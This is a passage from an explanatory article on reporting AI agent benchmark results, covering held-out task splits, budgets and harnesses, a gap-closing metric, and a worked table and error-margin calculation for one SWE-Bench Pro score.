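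This split makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 100 tasks leaves about 25 for the final score, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The same split would leave about three of McFadyen and colleagues' 12 FrontierMath problems. *AI Agents That Matter* found that many agent benchmarks also lack suitable held-out tasks. McFadyen and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using the same simple methods on every benchmark.

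### What recent reports state

Epoch AI's rules for the *MirrorCode* leaderboard specify the harness, the number of runs and the limits on tokens and time, so someone else could repeat the test. But a score measured at only one limit can't show whether the agents were still making progress when they reached it.

According to METR's note, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 instead compares the model's scores on a series of AI research tasks with scores that people reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. The result is easy to understand, but the threshold measures only human effort, so an agent that beats the 40-hour score passes whether its run costs $50 or $50,000.

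*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) replaces the single score with a grid of 432 combinations of task and settings, each with five runs. Its main measure is the share of the gap between the model alone and a specialist system that the agent closes:

share closed = (agent − model alone) / (specialist − model alone)

If the model alone scores 40, the specialist 80 and the agent 70, the agent has closed 75% of the gap between the model and the specialist. Runs that exhaust their budget without an answer get no score, so readers need the completion rate too. Otherwise an agent that finishes only when the work goes well could look better than one that always finishes.

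### A complete report of one score

McFadyen and colleagues give enough detail to assemble a full report of their result on SWE-Bench Pro with correctness feedback.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 68.7% of runs solved their task |
| Models | Average of Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, at high reasoning effort |
| Tasks | A fixed set of 100 from SWE-Bench Pro |
| Harness | ReAct loop in Inspect, with a command line and Python; the model summarises the conversation at 130,000 tokens |
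| Budget | 30 million tokens per run, including everything the model reads, writes and reasons |
| Submissions | Up to 999 per run; the run ends early after at least three equivalent answers in a row |
| Feedback | "Right" or "wrong" after each submission |
| Runs | Five per model and task, 3,000 in all |
| Selection rule | A run succeeds if any submission passes the hidden tests; the score averages all runs |
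| Failed runs | 31.0% of all runs ended in repeated answers and 0.3% ran out of tokens |
| Uncertainty | At most ±1.7 points for these tasks; up to ±9 points for similar tasks |

The two margins in the last row answer different questions. For a success rate p and n independent results, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.687 and n = 3,000, the standard error is 0.85 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.7. This margin covers only chance differences between runs on the same 100 tasks. To generalise to other tasks, the evaluator must also account for the choice of tasks. In the worst case, all 30 runs on each task would agree, and the 3,000 runs would contain only 100 independent results. The standard error would then be 4.6 points and the margin about 9, provided the 100 tasks resemble a random sample. To reduce this second margin much, the evaluator needs more tasks rather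 than more runs. NIST has tested statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each task and measure such uncertainty more efficiently.

The row on failed runs shows that a larger budget would add little. The score applies only to users who have tests as good as the benchmark's hidden ones. For users who have no such tests and take the first answer, the same runs give a score of about 53%.
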